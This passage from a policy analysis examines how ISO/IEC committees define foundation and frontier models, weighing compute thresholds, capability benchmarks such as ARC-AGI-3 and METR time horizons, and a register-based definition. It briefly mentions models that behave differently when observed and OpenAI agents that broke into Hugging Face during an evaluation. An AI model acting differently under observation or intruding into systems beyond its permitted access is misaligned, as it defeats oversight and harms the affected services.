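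The generative AI risk project took the opposite course. Its early outline, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, has a heading for definitions but no entries of its own, only an editor's note referring to the forthcoming amendment to the vocabulary. The introduction uses "foundation model" without explaining it. Yet the outline goes further on dangerous capabilities than anything SC 42 has published. One of its objectives is "no catastrophic threat" from generated knowledge, and it mentions malware, easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that behave differently when people are watching.

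However, the lack of terms shows in the outline's wording, as in the line "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its influence on societal safety and stability". Knowledge cannot consider anything, so the line gives the duty to nobody. The outline suggests that malicious users are difficult to control at the model level and that the companies providing platforms, services or products have to manage them. That may be right for a service with user accounts, but it would not help with stolen or published weights. The outline sets no level of capability at which anyone has to do more. It dates from 2024, and the working group may have rewritten it since.

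Both specifications on testing methods are about systems. According to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *Testing of AI — Part 7* gives "technology-agnostic" guidance on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and includes terms specific to that work. DIN's *Testing of AI* still listed Part 7 as an approved project in August 2026. ISO's *Testing of AI — Part 8* covers systems that answer text prompts with text. Its proposers wanted to set out what to assess without fixing quantities such as a minimum number of prompts.

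ISS's *Machine learning (ML) model description framework* is the project that deals most directly with models. It will set out how to document machine learning models throughout "the ML model life cycle". The 2022 vocabulary has no stages matching that phrase, so the drafters will probably have to define it. The framework could give developers a standard place to record what a model can do, but it will apply to every machine learning model, including single-purpose ones such as spam filters.

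Of the remaining two, ISO's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications* covers products rather than the models inside them. ISS's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* has a type of model in its title and is meant to include criteria for assessing performance, but it is a preliminary item and could still change completely or be dropped. No public text from any of the seven projects defines a frontier model or a capability level.

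### What local definitions cost

The two definitions of "AI model" show how quickly meanings can diverge. Voting on the final draft of the testing specification ended on 4 August 2025. Three weeks later, SC 42 began voting on its vocabulary amendment, which requires an AI model to be "used in an AI system". Stored weights that nobody has yet built into a product are therefore an AI model under the testing specification, but not under a strict reading of the amendment.

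Each definition works within its own document, because a standard's terms apply to that standard, but problems can arise when someone uses both. For example, a hospital might require a supplier to test every AI model under the testing specification and to list every foundation model as the vocabulary defines it. The supplier would have to test a stored model but could argue that it doesn't have to list that model. The hospital might not notice the mismatch, since both documents come from SC 42 and the terms look compatible.

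Companies' own terms already conflict in this way. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight AI developers with the Code and named published safety frameworks for five. In OpenAI's framework, "Critical" is the higher of two levels, while Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Level" for every threshold at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. A reader could easily mistake the two "critical" levels for equivalents.

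Waiting for a shared term can also delay a standard. Voting on the proposal for the generative AI risk project closed on 22 January 2025, according to ISO's ballot form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, and the amendment is not due until March 2027. The drafters probably work on other clauses during those 26 months, and a standard can take three years anyway, so the real delay may be small. The definition can also change in the meantime. According to the outline, the amendment defines generative AI as a type of AI that produces content similar to real data, but the ISO/IEC draft that went to a vote a year later defines it as a field of research and development.

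Disputes over which text governs can arise even within one document. The outline lists the vocabulary amendment among its normative references, but its clause on definitions adopts only the terms in ISO/IEC 22989:2022 and ISO/IEC 23053:2022. Because that clause cites the 2022 editions, a strict reader could conclude that the document would still not define "foundation model" after the amendment comes out. The drafters can easily fix this. A similar question will arise between committees, because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 adds its own definitions for classes of AI technology. An engineer who puts AI in a safety function may then have to reconcile IEC's terms with SC 42's.

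SC 42 seems to be aware of the problem. At its October 2024 plenary, it asked its working group on foundational standards for recommendations on coordinating terminology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). It also considered training project editors in terminology and planned to ask ISO for a software feature that would collect all the terms each standard imports.

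### Other explanations for the thin coverage

If committees can define terms themselves, a missing definition may not be why their standards set so few requirements for the most capable models. BSI's *Testing of AI — Part 8*, the proposal for the text-to-text specification, attributes this to the scope of existing testing standards, which are "agnostic to the type of AI system" and so give no specific guidance on generative AI. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, the proposal for the risk project, similarly identifies gaps in ISO's existing risk standards and notes that none of them defines who is responsible for what.

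Scope is a good explanation for why the European standards lack the definition, since the Commission asked only for standards on high-risk systems, but it is a weaker one for SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes the committee's scope as standardization "in the area of Artificial Intelligence", together with guidance for other committees, so SC 42 could start a project on frontier models now if enough of its members wanted one.

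Disagreement could still stop such a project, as Pouget and colleagues' remark about controversial material suggests, but SC 42's October 2024 resolutions approved all six requests for a ballot on a new project, even though five drew formal objections. One of these objections, from the United Kingdom and the United States, was to the model description framework, a model-level project on which seven other countries abstained. The framework became a registered project the following April. The record does not include the reasons for the objections or show what the drafters may have removed later to reach consensus.

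The consensus procedure is slow. At the same meeting, SC 42 supported a nine-month extension for ISO/IEC 42102, the taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, with a new publication date of 30 April 2027. The extension alone is as long as the Code's safety chapter took to draft. But IEC 61508, which has four levels with numerical targets, also came out of a consensus procedure, so such procedures can produce graded duties when experts agree on what to measure.

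The critics whom Pouget and colleagues cite would instead blame the dominance of large technology companies. SC 42's list of officers in late 2024 covers 11 countries, but it gives the officers' national bodies and not their employers, so it can't confirm or refute this. Countries without a large AI industry can also start projects. Singapore proposed the text-to-text specification, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. Its proposers report that model developers are increasingly asking for standard methods. This counts somewhat against the idea that developers are holding standards back, although a company might welcome a common way to test chatbots and still oppose a rule that could delay its next model.

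The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) represents the view that the science is not ready. Experts it convened from government, industry, academia and civil society worked towards a "gold standard" for risk tiers and concluded that a complete one needs further work. They preferred tiers that quantify the expected harm from dangerous capabilities, as in nuclear safety and aviation, with systematic qualitative analysis where numbers are not possible. This view explains the missing levels better than the other accounts. Even the Code's drafters, who had a suitable mandate and a small audience, left the levels to the companies and described safety methods as an "evolving challenge".

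It does not explain the missing duties, however. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that providers could take, which at least 91 percent considered technically feasible. Between 70 and 91 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62 to 87 percent supported independent audits before release. A company can report an incident or let in an auditor without a shared scale of capability. Feasible measures are not necessarily ready for a standard, since experts can agree that audits work without agreeing on what an auditor should check, but the survey is good evidence that there were duties to write down.

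### Evidence that would separate them

The comments that national bodies submit with their votes would be the most useful evidence for deciding between these explanations. If a working group refused a country's request for a requirement on highly capable models because the vocabulary has no such term, that would strongly support the vocabulary explanation. A refusal because the request was "out of scope" would point to the mandate, "no consensus" to the procedure, and "nobody can measure this" to the science. Such comments are rarely public, and a group may give a polite reason in place of the real one. Testing the participation explanation would also require knowing who employs the commenters.

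The amendment will provide a more accessible test of whether a lack of terms was holding drafters back. If it was, the generative AI risk project should gain duties specific to foundation models soon after SC 42 publishes the amendment. If the final guidance uses the new term only in its introduction, the drafters probably lacked something else. The test is only partial, because the amendment would still not give drafters a capability level.

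A European request for standards on general-purpose models would test how much the lack of a mandate matters. JTC 21 could take its category from the Act, so if it then wrote detailed duties quickly, the vocabulary cannot have been much of an obstacle there. The Code already suggests this, but it is weak evidence for any single explanation because its drafters differed from a standards committee in mandate, procedure and membership.

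The evidence so far suggests that the vocabulary is a secondary cause. The testing specification shows that a committee can work without a shared term, but drafters sometimes wait for one, as they did with the risk outline. The mandate probably matters more than the vocabulary in Europe, and the lack of an agreed measure matters more for capability levels everywhere. SC 42 planned for its experts to review the 2022 vocabulary internally 18 months before ISO's regular review in 2027. If a country used that review to propose a category for the most capable models, the committee would have to judge the proposal on its merits and could not object that the term was missing.

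## What would a usable definition of a frontier model need?

A usable definition would need a fixed test of capability, a required level that rises as models improve, and a body that can change both without revising the terminology standard. Training compute could help identify which models are worth testing, but it is a poor way to decide which are at the frontier.

A country that proposed such a definition to SC 42 could base it on any of five criteria. The table shows whether an outsider can check each criterion, whether it goes out of date, and how closely it matches a model's capabilities and the harm the model could cause.

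| Criterion | Can an outsider check it? | Does it go out of date? | Does it match capability? | Does it match risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, as small models become versatile | Only roughly | Poorly |
| Training compute | Rarely, unless the developer publishes it | Yes, within a few years | Roughly, and worst near the frontier | Poorly for specialised models |
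| Measured capability | Yes, with access and a fixed test | The test does, once models get nearly everything right | Yes, for the tasks in the test | Only if the test includes dangerous tasks |
| Position relative to the best models | Only as well as the measure behind the ranking | No | Yes, if the ranking uses capability | Partly, because an overtaken model can still do harm |
| Number of users | Rarely | Slowly | No | For some kinds of harm |

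### Counting abilities instead of tasks

The ISO/IEC draft relies on breadth, and its main weakness is that nobody has agreed how to count tasks. A definition could instead count abilities. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) develops a method of this kind for the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. It is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission expects the studies to inform its work under the Act, but they do not represent its position (European Commission, 2025).

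Burden and colleagues start from 14 abilities that other researchers had adapted from a theory of human intelligence, and keep four: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstracting from examples, and reasoning with numbers and logic. They recommend a set of more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability each question demands. Evaluators then test a model on the questions, and its score for an ability is the level of difficulty at which it gets half the answers right. When they score one ability, they leave out questions that demand more of another, so that a badly worded sum does not lower a model's arithmetic score.

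They would also like to tie the levels to the share of people who can answer a question, so that about one person in a thousand could answer one at level 3. Confirming level 5 directly would take about 100,000 volunteers, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

Finally, the evaluators average the four scores and compare the result with a pass mark. The outcome depends heavily on the pass mark and hardly at all on the kind of average. Of the 15 models in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the series behind the first ChatGPT, averages 2.30 and would fail at any mark the researchers considered. They think a mark of 4.0 fits the usual idea of a general-purpose model and expect GPT-4o to qualify at that mark, although its average in their results is 3.90. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 3.73, so it would not count as general-purpose at 4.0, even though Epoch AI estimates its training compute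 at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the AI Act to presume systemic risk. A model with about 14 billion parameters, which its developers trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, passes with 4.13.

The method gives an outsider something definite to check, but it does not make breadth a good measure of the frontier. At a threshold of 4.5, only OpenAI's o1 passes, and at that level the test measures how good a model is. The method also does little to identify specialised dangers, because its protocol first excludes models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks. That would exclude the protein model in the earlier comparison, however useful it was for designing toxins.

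### Training compute as a first filter

Developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before they start training it, without running any tests. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made an early case for using compute as an "initial filter", a simple way to pick out models for closer attention. They discuss risk estimates and capability evaluations as alternative measures. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), legislators rely on compute mainly because it gives them an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

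The argument is strong as long as compute remains a filter for deciding which models to test. Leaving a dangerous model unexamined is worse than making the developer of a weak model run some unnecessary tests. A sensible threshold would therefore be well below the frontier, even if that caused many false alarms.

A definition of "frontier model" has to be accurate for the most capable models, where training compute is least reliable as a measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than its predecessor, and finds that it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Until about 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, than on the later training that refines it. New techniques for training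 models to reason then made the later stage much more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training and match a model that would have taken $200 million and $2 million.

A threshold set between the two models would have classed GPT-4.5 as a frontier model and left out its better successor. Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic even before the successor.

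Epoch counted only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, including experiments. Epoch also expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been a brief exception. But the orderings by capability and by training compute had been diverging for a while. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

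The other objection is that a fixed threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) puts 23 models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold at the end of 2024 and forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. Its growth rates imply about 45 at the end of 2025 and 77 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's latest count has 33 models, plus 22 that it cannot rule out, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. The forecast for mid-2025 falls between 23 and 45, so it seems to have been on course, and the number today is probably much higher than 33.

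California's threshold of 10²⁶ will keep the number of models above it small for only a short time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 24 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts around 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 depending on investment and on how many companies train large models. It concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. A supervisor with enough staff might manage 235 models, but it would be odd to call them all frontier models.

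Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure. Many developers do not publish their compute, so Epoch estimates it for some models from their test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the method gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly puts it above the EU threshold. For these models, an outsider who uses compute to avoid testing capability is still relying on capability tests. A regulator can demand a developer's records, but an ISO standard gives nobody that power.

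Finally, a general compute threshold is a poor measure of specialised risks. Epoch searched for biology models above 10²⁵ operations and found none, so a threshold at that level would have missed every protein model then known. A lower threshold for particular kinds of data, like the one for biological sequences in the revoked American order, would solve part of this problem but add another number to keep up to date.

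### Why a capability score needs a fixed test

A definition could instead be based on direct measurements of capability, but real scores vary with the set-up as much as those in the hypothetical hacking test did. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize uses it to measure how quickly a player works out the rules, and people can solve every game.

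In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that runs the games and controls what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, as OpenAI designed the model to work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it moves:

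| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose a standard defined a frontier model as one that scores at least 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would qualify at one of its six reasoning settings with the Standard harness and at all six with the other harness. Scores don't even rise consistently with more reasoning, since with the Standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

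OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

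Comparing scores from different set-ups can be very misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, so the like-for-like gap was smaller but still very large.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A definition meant to rank models could reasonably use the first. A definition meant to trigger safety duties would do better with the second, because a thief or a careless employee would use whatever setup works best. Developers' incentives also depend on the definition's purpose. OpenAI had good reason to argue for the settings that produced a high score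 when the score was good publicity. If a high score brought expensive duties, a developer would have a reason to prefer the standard harness.

Time horizons, another widely quoted measure, have a different problem. METR defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model can be expected to complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added this warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A definition that required a 20-hour horizon would therefore depend on measurements that METR cannot yet make reliably for the models the definition is meant to cover.

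The results also depend increasingly on the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. A model measured at ten hours could have dropped to eight, and if the standard had set the threshold at nine, the model would have stopped being a frontier model because of the correction alone.

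A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, and about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. In the same post, METR argues that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20 percent above the previous best, so any cutoff between scores this close will be partly arbitrary. METR's page also lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon, and a definition that relied on METR would leave their status undecided.

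To be usable, a definition such as "a model with a time horizon of at least ten hours" would also have to name the edition of the test, the tools and reasoning setting the model gets, the number of attempts, and how the time horizon is calculated.

### Measuring distance from the best model

A definition that compares models with each other does not need a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's database defines a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it came out. This never goes out of date and always produces a short list. But a model as good as GPT-5 could miss the list if five weaker models had used more compute. The sixth-place model would also be left out, even though it might be almost as dangerous as the fifth.

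Comparing models' capabilities works better. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another Joint Research Centre study, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) devised a method for judging whether a model matches "the most advanced" models, as the AI Act puts it. They combine several tests into one score and compare it with the score of a reference model that the authority chooses.

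Their worked example uses four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of a mathematics set called MATH, and HumanEval (short programming exercises). To weight them, they gather the results of more than 30 models and use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination on which the models differ most. With each test result written as a fraction, this gives:

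Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o, the reference model, scores 0.99. A hypothetical model that got 70, 50, 60 and 90 percent on the four tests would score 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.37 and count as having high-impact capabilities. A model that got 66, 42, 50 and 85 percent would score 0.67 and not qualify.

To save money, the researchers suggest doing the tests in stages. In their example, a developer whose model scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro can stop testing. They also specify the instructions, the settings and the number of runs, which deals with much of the problem that ARC-AGI-3 illustrates. Tests of agents, which act over many steps with tools, are harder to specify, and the researchers propose a minimum set of tools for them. If a regulator gets a substantially better result than the developer with the same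 methods, the regulator's result counts.

The method still depends on someone choosing a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the authority, and GPT-4o, from 2024, would now be far too weak a reference for a frontier class. The tests also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they suspected that HumanEval had already stopped separating the leading models by May 2025.

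A rising reference also means that a model can leave the class without becoming any safer. The reasoning behind the Code of Practice's exemption for models worse than a downloadable one would support removing such a model from the class, but not if the better models run only in their developers' data centres. A general score is also not a reliable measure of particular dangers. None of the four tests covers hacking or weapons, so a standard that imposed duties because of those dangers would need a separate level for each, much like the Code's risk tiers.

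### Number of users

Another Joint Research Centre study proposes that a model's reach, the number of people using it, could be a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider business users.

Reach matters for harms that grow with the number of users. A mediocre chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice to 200 million people may do more damage than a brilliant one with a thousand users. But reach is a poor guide to harm that comes from capability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an evaluation and had no customers. Usually only the developer knows how many users a model has, and if the weights are public, even the developer may not know. A standard could sensibly have a category for widely used models, as long as nobody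 treated it as a substitute for a category based on capability.

### Keeping the numbers outside the vocabulary

A usable threshold will need frequent changes, which a vocabulary is badly suited to. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating four things every six months, possibly with the help of an expert group: the tests, the thresholds, the reference models and the instructions for running the tests. SC 42's generative AI amendment will have taken about 41 months if it comes out in March 2027 as planned, long enough for six such updates.

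The vocabulary could instead contain a short definition that refers to a register, such as "a foundation model that reaches the level given in the current register for at least one kind of task, under the test conditions given there". This definition contains no requirement, so it complies with the drafting rules. It would include a leading chatbot but exclude a spam filter and a small laptop model. It could also include a protein model if the register had a biology test, even though neither the EU's method for general-purpose models nor a large compute threshold would cover that model.

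The numbers could go in a register run by a separate body, which could update them without amending the standard. ISO already does something similar with country codes. The standard sets the rules, and a maintenance agency adds and removes codes between editions. An annex would be more familiar, and it can work well in EU law, because legislators can let the Commission amend an annex without reopening the whole act. But an annex to an ISO standard is part of the document, so changing it would require another amendment and another round of votes.

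The register should list tests, and the levels at which a model counts as frontier, rather than the names of frontier models. Developers could then classify their own models, and auditors could repeat the tests. If the register listed names, a developer would have no duties until somebody else had examined its model, and an unreleased model might never appear. The register could also set a training compute threshold, well below the compute used for the leading models, above which a developer has to run the tests. Compute would then only determine which models need testing.

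A usable definition would also need a rule for fine-tuning. Another study for the Joint Research Centre examines when a modified model should count as a new one. It proposes comparing the model's abilities or answers before and after the change, or using a stand-in such as the compute used for fine-tuning. Setting a threshold is difficult, according to the study. The register could require a new test after any fine-tuning above a given amount of compute, though some of those tests would be unnecessary.

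A register has drawbacks too. The group that maintains it would have considerable power, and national bodies that had voted for the definition would not get a vote on each new level. It would help somewhat to publish the reasons for every change, as Burden and colleagues suggest for their pass mark, and to give companies notice, since a model they had classified correctly in January could otherwise belong in a different class by July. Public test questions can also leak into training data and inflate scores, while secret ones make it harder for developers to check their own models. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that an authority could host some tests on an online service, so that developers could run them without seeing the questions.

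A standard that cites the register would also have to use either a dated or an undated reference. A dated reference would fix the level, which will soon be too low. With an undated reference, the standard's requirements can apply to different models every six months without a vote by the committee that wrote them. Some national bodies might find that hard to accept.
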